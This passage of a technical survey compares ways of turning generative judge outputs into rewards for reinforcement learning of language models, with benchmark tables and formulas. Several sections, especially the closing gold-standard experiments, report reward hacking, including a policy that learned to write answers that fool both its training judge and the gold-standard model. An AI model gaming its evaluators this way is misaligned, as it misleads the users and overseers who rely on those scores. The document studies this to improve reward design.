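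Even an unsaturated probability measures the judge's confidence, not how much better the answer is. A judge may assign a probability near 1 to one of two near-identical essays because the other has a wrong date. A Bradley-Terry model computes the probability from the difference between the two scores, so a larger margin always means higher confidence, but a judge that writes its verdict has no such constraint.

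One response is to drop the reasoning. The study's version follows *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a generative reward model first on unlabelled data and then on preferences. With 8-billion-parameter judges, removing the reasoning lowered the policy's AlpacaEval2 win rate from 35.8 to 35.1 per cent but raised its scores on the other four benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

### Counting wins within a group

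The first method that *RRC* proposes ignores the probabilities and has the judge compare every pair of rollouts in the group. The reward of a rollout is the number of others it beats, times a constant α:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the judge prefers answer i to answer j, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, four rollouts that win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons get rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.112, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34.

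If wins were the only reward, normalising the advantages would cancel the constant α. But when the policy reasons before answering, the trainer also adds 1 point for correct formatting, so α sets how much wins count relative to formatting. Results were stable for α between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined gradually above 1. The researchers attribute the decline to amplified noise, but normalisation would remove a common factor, so the decline more likely comes from the changed balance between wins and formatting.

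Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. A, B and C then have two wins each. Their advantages are 0.58 each and D's is -1.73, so training steers the policy away from D but does not favour any of the other three over the others.

To resolve such a cycle, the researchers ask the judge about each pair several times and use the votes as weights. Say that out of eight votes A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, C beats A by 5 to 3, and D loses every vote. The procedure accepts the most lopsided results first:

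1. It places A, B and C above D, since those votes were unanimous.
2. It places A above B, which has a lead of six votes.
3. It places B above C, which has a lead of four. A must now also be above C.
4. It discards C's win over A, because accepting it would recreate the cycle.

The final order is A, B, C, D, with rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 respectively. This order contradicts 8 of the 48 votes, fewer than any other. Choosing the order that contradicts the fewest votes is called the Kemeny rule, and the procedure is a fast approximation to it. Leaving out the procedure lowered the AlpacaEval2 win rate by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judges and by 1.9 points with the larger ones.

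A cycle decided by 5 votes to 3 may mean only that the three answers are about equally good, but the repair still lowers C's advantage from 0.58 to -0.45, so training now makes C less likely.

### Wins against fixed anchors

The second method compares each rollout with a fixed set of n reference answers, called anchors:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ a_k]$$

A frozen reference model writes the anchors before training starts. If the current policy wrote them, they would improve as the policy did, and an answer of unchanged quality would receive a lower and lower reward. Since the rollouts are never compared with each other, preference cycles among them cannot arise. The main experiments used 8 anchors for each group of 8 rollouts, which takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair of rollouts in a group would take 28.

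Two rollouts that beat the same number of anchors get the same reward, even if the judge would prefer one of them in a direct comparison, so the rewards only loosely preserve the judge's ordering. A fixed set of anchors can also become too easy to beat. Once every rollout beats all eight, every reward is 0.8 and every advantage is zero.

### What the ranking methods achieved

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, fine-tuned on 6,000 examples and then trained with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. The judges had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the 40,500 human preferences in HelpSteer3. Unlike the scalar model, the generative judge was also trained on people's written explanations. This extra data may account for some of its lead over the scalar model, but it doesn't affect the comparisons between ways of using the generative judge.

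AlpacaEval2 gives the percentage of 805 prompts on which a language model rates the policy's answer above GPT-4's, corrected for answer length. WildBench is another chat benchmark scored by a language model. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics, both with known answers. The policy in this table reasons before it answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
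|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Token probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

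The chat results need some caution because the evaluators, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are language models whose preferences may resemble those of the judge that trained the policy. The researchers also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation prompts under the AlpacaEval2 protocol, with reference answers from GPT-4o. This selection probably raises the AlpacaEval2 figures for every method. It helps most where results vary most between checkpoints, but doesn't inherently favour ranking.

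The benchmarks with known answers are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. On MATH-500, anchors with a single vote beat token probabilities by 6.6 points. The standard error of such a difference on 500 problems is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though the study gives no error margins and a second training run might turn out differently. On MMLU-Redux, the same method beat token probabilities by 4 points but only matched the policy's score before training. Training with the scalar model or with token probabilities lowered that score, and only the two ranking methods with 8 votes raised it, by less than 2 points.

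Ranking uses more judgements than the token-probability method, which could account for the gain. The researchers therefore gave both methods the same number of judge queries, using 3-billion-parameter judges. With majority voting, the token-probability method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval2, against 36.4 for wins within the group and 35.8 for anchors. The differences on MATH-500 were smaller, with scores of 45.2, 45.6 and 46.4 in the same order.

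A third variant averaged the probabilities from repeated judgements. This should undo much of the saturation, since a judge that prefers an answer in six of eight attempts would give it an average of about 0.75. Yet the variant scored only 30.1 on AlpacaEval2, lower than a single judgement had, so saturation can't be the whole explanation. The token-probability method also compares each answer with only one opponent, the reference answer, while the ranking methods use seven or eight. Adding up saturated probabilities over eight anchors would give almost the same number as counting wins over them. Much of the ranking methods' advantage may therefore come from the variety of opponents, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of ranking.

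More votes and more anchors both improved the results, with diminishing returns. Most of the benefit from anchors came from the first 8 or 16, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers suspect that so many answers from one model become repetitive. Extra votes didn't always help. For a policy that answers without reasoning first, using 8 votes changed the AlpacaEval2 result with anchors from 35.2 to 34.8.

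### Whether a count of wins measures margins

*RRC* argues that win counts reflect margins because a much better answer beats more of its rivals. This is true only if other answers rank between the two being compared. In any group of four without ties or cycles, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the advantages are the same whether the answers are nearly identical or very different.

If four answers have true qualities of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2, the advantages based on true quality are 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and -1.73, while those based on win counts are 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34. Win counts preserve the order, but they give the third answer a negative advantage, so it becomes less likely even though it is almost as good as the best. If all four answers were equally good, the judge would still have to pick a winner in each pair, and any consistent ranking it produced would lead to a full-sized update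 despite there being no difference in quality.

Anchors work better here, provided they vary in quality. If the three good answers each beat seven of eight anchors and the bad one beats one, the advantages are 0.58 for each good answer and -1.73 for the bad one, close to the ideal. The precision of the reward depends on how many anchors fall within the range of quality where the rollouts differ.

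The two methods also differ in theory. Subtracting the group mean is normally harmless because one answer doesn't affect the rewards of the others. Win counts break this condition, since one answer's win is another's loss. The total number of wins in a group is fixed, so the policy can't raise its average reward by improving. For such rewards, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO multiplies the effect of the wins by K/(K-1), where K is the group size. Their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation. For groups of eight the factor is 1.14, which matters little because it acts like a slightly higher learning rate.

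They also show that with pairwise rewards in which one answer gains what the other loses, the update is in general not the gradient of any objective, so training need not increase any fixed quantity. If the judge's preferences contain a cycle, the policy could in principle move from answers like B to answers like A, then to answers like C, and back to B. Rewards from fixed anchors avoid this because they depend only on the answer itself. In the results above, however, anchors and group wins performed about equally well.

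Margins are useful only if they are accurate, and a judge's margins may be less accurate than its ranking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this in image generation by converting the scores of an existing reward model, UnifiedReward, into win rates within each group, which discarded the margins and added no information. Training directly on the scores made the images drift towards a dark style, a form of reward hacking, and training on the win rates greatly reduced the drift. A few inflated scores can dominate a group's advantages, whereas win rates limit how far any one answer can stand out.

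### Tournaments among rollouts

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of turning the same judge's feedback into rewards. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the web and wrote long research reports, which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged using a rubric for each question. Apart from the untrained baseline, the methods differed only in how they turned this feedback into rewards.

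In the simplest version of the method, the trainer shuffles eight rollouts into four pairs. The judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners go on to semi-finals and a final, for seven comparisons in total. Each win earns a point, so the overall winner gets 3 points, the other finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the rest 0. Because a good answer may be paired with the best one in the first round and score 0, the trainer repeats the tournament with new pairings and adds up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest 1.

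These are the overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports:

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.1 | – |
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate scores for each rubric item | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate rubric scores, each normalised on its own (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
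| 1 tournament | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 3 tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 tournaments | 47.0 | 53.8 |

How a judgement is converted into a reward can matter a great deal. After two epochs, the policy trained on one overall score was no better than the untrained model, while the policy trained on four tournaments scored 23 points higher. But the results are too erratic to show which conversion is best. The policy trained on three tournaments scored 6 points higher than the one trained on four after one epoch, and 7 points lower after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best design changes as the rollouts become more alike, but most of their results come from one training run each, and ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. The model that supplied the rewards also gave the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

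Normalising each rubric score separately brought absolute scores level with the all-pairs win rate by the second epoch, so the table doesn't show that absolute scores are unsuitable either.

### Judges trained to give usable scores

Another approach is to train the judge so that its written scores work as rewards. Song and colleagues did this using ordinary preference pairs, without any human scores for single answers. For each pair, their judge writes four critiques with scores for the better answer and four for the worse one. A judgement of the better answer earns

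$$r_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i > \bar{s}_{\text{worse}} + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the bar denotes the average score of the worse answer. Judgements of the worse answer earn +1 if they fall below the better answer's average by more than δ. The margin δ is 0 if people called the answer "better" and 1 if they called it "much better".

Suppose the better answer gets 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the worse one gets 6, 6, 5 and 7, which average 6. With δ = 0, the scores of 8, 7 and 7 earn +1 and the 5 earns -1. The judge sees only one answer at a time, so it has to apply the same standard to both to earn the reward consistently.

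The researchers also tried rewarding the judge for the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, but training collapsed. The judge kept widening gaps between answers it had already ranked correctly, so the scores moved towards the ends of the scale without the judge getting better at measuring how far apart the answers were.

The written score compared well with pairwise judging as a reward. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the WebInstruct dataset and tested it on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. With one judgement per rollout, accuracy rose from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent, more than with the pairwise judge RRM-32B or a scalar model. Averaging four judgements raised it to 56.6 per cent, more than the pairwise judge RM-R1 achieved with the same amount of computation. For Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 65.0 per cent, close to the 66.6 per cent from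 training on the known answers.

These results weaken the claim in *RRC* that generative judges should rank rather than score, but they don't refute it. The judges differed in their base models and training as well as their output, and exam questions have right answers in a way that most chat requests don't.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 varied prompts, sampling rollouts in groups of four and using the written scores of their 4-billion-parameter judge as the reward. On the creative writing prompts of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2, the policy's score rose from 14.4 to 42.9, and to 48.0 when the trainer averaged four scores per rollout. With a version of the judge that wrote new criteria for each answer instead of one list for the whole group, the policy scored 37.6. Although a language model again did the scoring, the comparison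 suggests that written scores make better rewards when the judge applies the same criteria to every rollout in a group.

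## Training runs that compare generative judges with other rewards

A trainer can give a judge a shared list of criteria, a reference answer, or a rubric prepared in advance for the prompt. Training the same policy with and without such an aid shows how much it helps.

### Judges with a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. Rule-based checkers often fail at this outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the work needed to push a box. The reference answer was 4.9 J, and a rule-based checker marked the model's answer of 4.9 N·m wrong, although the two units are equivalent.

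They replaced the rule with a generative verifier of only 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference and the policy's final answer, then writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict of true or false. They trained it on answers and verdicts produced by Google's Gemini 2.0, which would have been too expensive to run throughout training. The policy receives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, minus up to 0.5 if the answer's length differs from that of the reference. If the program can't find a final answer in the response, the reward is -0.5.

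On a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the rule accepted 22.2 per cent and the generative verifier 78.7 per cent. These figures reflect only one kind of error, rejecting correct answers, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100 per cent. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error in training, because a policy can learn to produce them.

The difference in training was much smaller. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps with each checker, on questions from many academic subjects:

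| Test | Before training | Rule | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics, seven tests | 40.3 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

All of these tests have known answers, although GPT-4o judged whether the mathematics answers matched them. The rule alone produced 6.5 of the 8.5 points gained on MMLU-Pro, but it stopped helping after about 60 steps, while the policy trained with the verifier kept improving. The gap on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only three of its 198 questions. The gap on MMLU-Pro is more reliable because that test has about 12,000 questions, though each figure comes from a single training run.

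GRPO may explain why a rule that misses so many correct answers still trains a policy well. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. If the rule accepts all four, they get advantages of 1 and the others get -1. If it accepts only one, that answer gets 2.65 and the other seven get -0.38 each, including the three that are correct. The update still favours a correct answer, but also wording that the rule accepts. As the policy adopts that wording, the rule should reject fewer correct answers.

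The choice of training questions affected SuperGPQA scores more than the choice of checker did. Training on all subjects instead of mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 29.8 to 34.2 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 35.6 to 39.5.

Some methods use the reference answer without a verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains the policy to raise the probability of the reference answer given the policy's own reasoning, so the trainer doesn't have to keep a second model in memory. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SuperGPQA and mathematics, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained with a verifier. *RLPR* (2025) also uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) gives partial credit according to how consistent the policy's answers are with the reference. Most of the useful information seems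 to come from the reference rather than the judge.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics break the judgement of an answer into smaller questions, which is useful when quite different answers can be equally good and checking for equivalence isn't enough. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from these references, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the science ones. A typical rubric has seven or eight criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

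In the explicit version of the method, a judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding a pitfall.

One prompt describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is harmful. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. One gives only the dose, 150 mEq over four hours. The other calculates the deficit from all the patient's data and then recommends the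 full 780 mEq.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Short answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | No | No |
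| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 | 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 |

The answer that recommends five times the reference dose gets the higher reward. This ranking also depends on how strictly the judge reads the fourth criterion, which in full requires the calculation "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". The second answer never notes an adjusted dose, so a strict judge would mark the criterion as unmet, and that answer's reward would fall to 0.32.

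In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, so it can give a low score to an answer that recommends a dangerous dose even if the rest of the answer is correct. The implicit version did better overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. The explicit version also needs about 120 judgements per prompt for a group of 16 rollouts, while the implicit version needs 16.

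### What rubrics added in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared rewards based on rubrics with a baseline in which the same judge gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics improved the policy's score by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

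A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
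| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |

A rubric alone and a reference alone were about equally useful, and turning the reference into a rubric added about 4 points. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the reference baseline, but a gap of 0.3 points doesn't support this. Two experiments that appear to use the same configuration scored 35.9 and 37.2, so the gap between the physicians' rubrics and the model's is also too small to matter. Imitating expert answers without a reward scored only 20.4.

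The number of criteria mattered more than their weights. A policy trained on the essential criteria alone scored 34.9, compared with 37.2 for the full rubric. Removing the criteria's importance labels raised the score to 38.8.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the policies' answers on HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write answers that satisfy checklists or that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because its questions have known answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

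Rubrics could also become less useful as the policy improves. Once every rollout in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and GRPO cancels it. Gunjal and colleagues suggest changing the criteria's weights during training to emphasize essential facts first and style later. EvoLM, a 2026 method cited by *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), goes further and develops the rubrics along with the policy. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than either reward alone.

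### Judges that rely on their own criteria

When a judge has no reference or prepared rubric, the result of training depends on what the judge has learned. Wang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They rewarded their judge for making the same points as human critics, then used it to train one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and used a judge trained on verdicts alone to train another. Each copy trained for 100 steps on prompts from HelpSteer3. Both judges had 7 billion parameters, and a tournament converted their pairwise verdicts into scores.

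Four language models then compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2. On average, they chose the policy trained with the critique-based judge in 52.3 per cent of cases and the other in 39.4 per cent, with the rest tied. The first policy won with all four models, by 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by less than 6 with Kimi K2.5. Its answers were shorter, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result.

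On benchmarks, the critique-based judge had been only about 2 points more accurate, so a small difference in accuracy can apparently accompany a large difference in training results. But Wang and colleagues trained only one policy with each judge and none with a scalar model. Their result shows that one way of training a generative judge is better than another, but it doesn't compare generative judges with scalar ones.

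The same is true of the Arena-Hard results of Hu and colleagues, who compared their 4-billion-parameter judge with another generative judge, CompassJudger1-32B. With groups of eight rollouts, Qwen3-8B scored 49.1 on creative writing when trained with the small judge and 39.4 with the large one. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 18.2 and 13.6. The small judge was also 18 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, so in this comparison the more accurate judge was also more useful for training.

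Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, do include a scalar baseline. Their judge learns to explain its verdicts without needing people to write most of the explanations:

1. The researchers train a 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3. Given two answers and the preferred one, it learns to explain the preference.
2. This model adds explanations to a million preference pairs that have none, and the judge learns from them.
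3. The judge labels 500,000 new pairs itself, using a majority vote and discarding uncertain labels. The larger model explains these labels, and the judge trains again on the enlarged dataset. This step runs three times.
4. The judge receives final training on HelpSteer3.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7 on RM-Bench, against 76.0 for a scalar model and 79.2 for a generative judge trained from the same base on the same labelled pairs. Wang, Mu and colleagues also report that policies trained with it using Proximal Policy Optimization consistently did better on AlpacaEval2 than those trained with the baselines. The baselines lacked the 1.5 million additional pairs and the explanations from a larger model, and either of these could account for the improvement, rather than reasoning during training.

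### Where the gains come from

None of these experiments had people compare the trained policies. They also differ in how closely they match the judges' size and compute.

| Comparison | Judge size | Judge computation | What scored the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier or rule, Ma and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters against none | Much higher for the verifier | Known answers |
| Rubric or direct score, Gunjal and colleagues | Equal | One score each, but the rubric has to be written and read | GPT-4o-mini; known answers for GPQA |
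| Human critiques or verdicts alone, Wang and colleagues | Equal | Same tournament, though critiques may differ in length | Four language models |
| Small or large judge, Hu and colleagues | 4 billion against 32 billion | Probably lower for the small judge | A language model |
| GRAM-R² or scalar model, Wang, Mu and colleagues | Equal | Higher for GRAM-R² | A language model |

A small judge can also produce these gains. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on medical prompts with four judges, each with and without a rubric. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7, above the scores of policies trained with Qwen-32B (25.4) or GPT-4o-mini (25.3) without a rubric. With the other three judges, the rubric added 0.1, 0.8 and 2.6 points. The gains don't follow a clear pattern by judge size, which suggests that they include a good deal of random variation.

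Listing the criteria in advance appears to help even when a weak model writes them, so knowledge passed on from a stronger model seems to explain only a small part of the gain. When Qwen-7B wrote the HealthBench rubrics without seeing any references, the trained policy scored 31.9, compared with 34.2 when GPT-4o wrote them. Both scores are well above the 23.9 for a judge with no rubric, although that run used a slightly smaller training set.

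Reasoning by the judge can't explain the advantage of the implicit rubric method, because the judge was instructed to give a score immediately, with or without a rubric. Writing the rubric is a form of reasoning, but it happens once per prompt, before training starts.

The best evidence for longer reasoning, when judges generate similar amounts of text in total, concerns their accuracy. *Think-RM* (2025) trained several judges from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 6,000 preference pairs. One wrote about 1,400 tokens before each verdict and scored 86.4 on RewardBench. Another, trained on short human explanations, wrote about 113 tokens per verdict and scored 81.8 with a majority vote over 16 judgements, which took about 1,800 tokens in total. A scalar model scored 78.1.

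*Think-RM* also used its judges to train policies on 3,000 prompts. The trainer compared every pair in a group of four rollouts and divided each verdict by the length of the judge's reasoning, so verdicts with longer reasoning counted less. This assumed that the judge reasons longer when the answers are close. The scalar model scored each answer separately. The two policies differed in both the judge and how its output became a reward, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

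## Controlled experiments with a simulated gold standard

Most of the training comparisons above use a language model to score the finished policies, so a higher score may reflect only that model's preferences. Human ratings at every stage of every run would help show whether the policies had improved, but they would be expensive. Some researchers instead use a strong model in place of human raters. They define its preferences as correct and can have it score as many new answers as the experiment needs.

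### How the design works

1. A strong model, called the gold standard, scores or compares a large set of stored answers.
2. Smaller judges learn to reproduce its verdicts.
3. Policies train against the smaller judges and never receive a reward from the gold standard.
4. At regular intervals the policy answers a set of test prompts, and both its training judge and the gold standard score the answers.

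If both scores rise, the policy is improving by the gold standard's criteria. If the training judge's score rises while the gold standard's falls, the policy is exploiting a difference between the two.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for this work with scalar models. Their gold standard had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold score first rose and then stalled or fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

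$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting one. K is zero if the two are identical, and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the original would rarely have written.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured this with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and scalar reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the improvement under the gold standard followed

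$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

closely enough to explain 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Once K reaches about log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks making the answers worse. More data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12 per cent. The experiments selected or reweighted the answers of a fixed model and involved no reinforcement learning, so they are only a rough guide to training with a generative judge.

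### Judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b

Liu, Yu and colleagues applied the design to generative judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI whose chain of thought researchers can read. It gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 answers, and Qwen3 models learned from these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning as well as its scores, which is known as distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

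$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold standard's score, ŝ is the judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. An unusable score earned -1. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut the share of malformed judgements from between 5 and 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Three policies trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

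Every non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold standard peaked and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

Policies trained with the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also ended up with nearly perfect scores from the training judge, but this time the gold standard's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smaller 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually got worse, though less severely than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

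### What the best-scoring policy had learned

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got its late jump in scores by learning to write answers that judges score highly but that don't serve the user. The researchers found this behaviour consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected. The judging prompt already instructed the gold standard to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones. The researchers revised the prompt several more times to target this behaviour, but the gold standard still failed to detect it.

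The same answers also scored well with a judge that was not used in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing prompts, compared with 89.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4 for OpenAI's o3. On the hard prompts it scored only 39.1. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, learned similar behaviour and scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses judges to rank models.

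This changes how we should interpret the rising gold scores. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges found weaknesses that the gold standard didn't share, so their gold scores fell. The distilled judges had learned to reason like the gold standard and probably inherited some of its weaknesses. A policy that exploited a shared weakness would score well with both the distilled judge and the gold standard. If so, reward hacking happened with both kinds of judge, but the gold scores revealed it only in the policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

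### Agreement and value in training

Before training any policies, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 stored answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The table shows alpha alongside the trained policies' results.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
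|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 982 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, distilled, full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
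| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with 200 tokens |

Agreement with the gold standard barely predicted which policies would keep their gains. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one that scored almost 4 points lower did not, at least as measured by the gold standard. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point, yet only one led to reward hacking. One likely reason is that agreement was measured on stored answers from ordinary models, which had not been trained to score well with these judges.

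The ablations also show that judges taught to reason by reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold standard's reasoning, did no better in training than judges that didn't reason. Providing the gold standard's rubrics raised agreement with it from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for a trained one, but policies trained with the rubric-guided judge still hacked the reward. The same failure could lie behind the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because one model supplied both the rewards and the grades.

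Longer reasoning was associated with better results, but the judges that reasoned longer had also copied more of the gold standard's reasoning. The judge with the shortest reasoning was also trained on fewer examples, 125,000 compared with about 165,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes a judge harder to fool or a closer copy of the gold standard.

### One gold standard, and a contrary result

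All the results in this experiment depend on a single gold-standard model, which turned out to be easy to deceive. The policies were also small, and the strongest effect appeared in only one of them. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models. No people rated the answers, so it is unknown whether the distilled judges ever made a policy more useful, for example in the slow phase before the jump.

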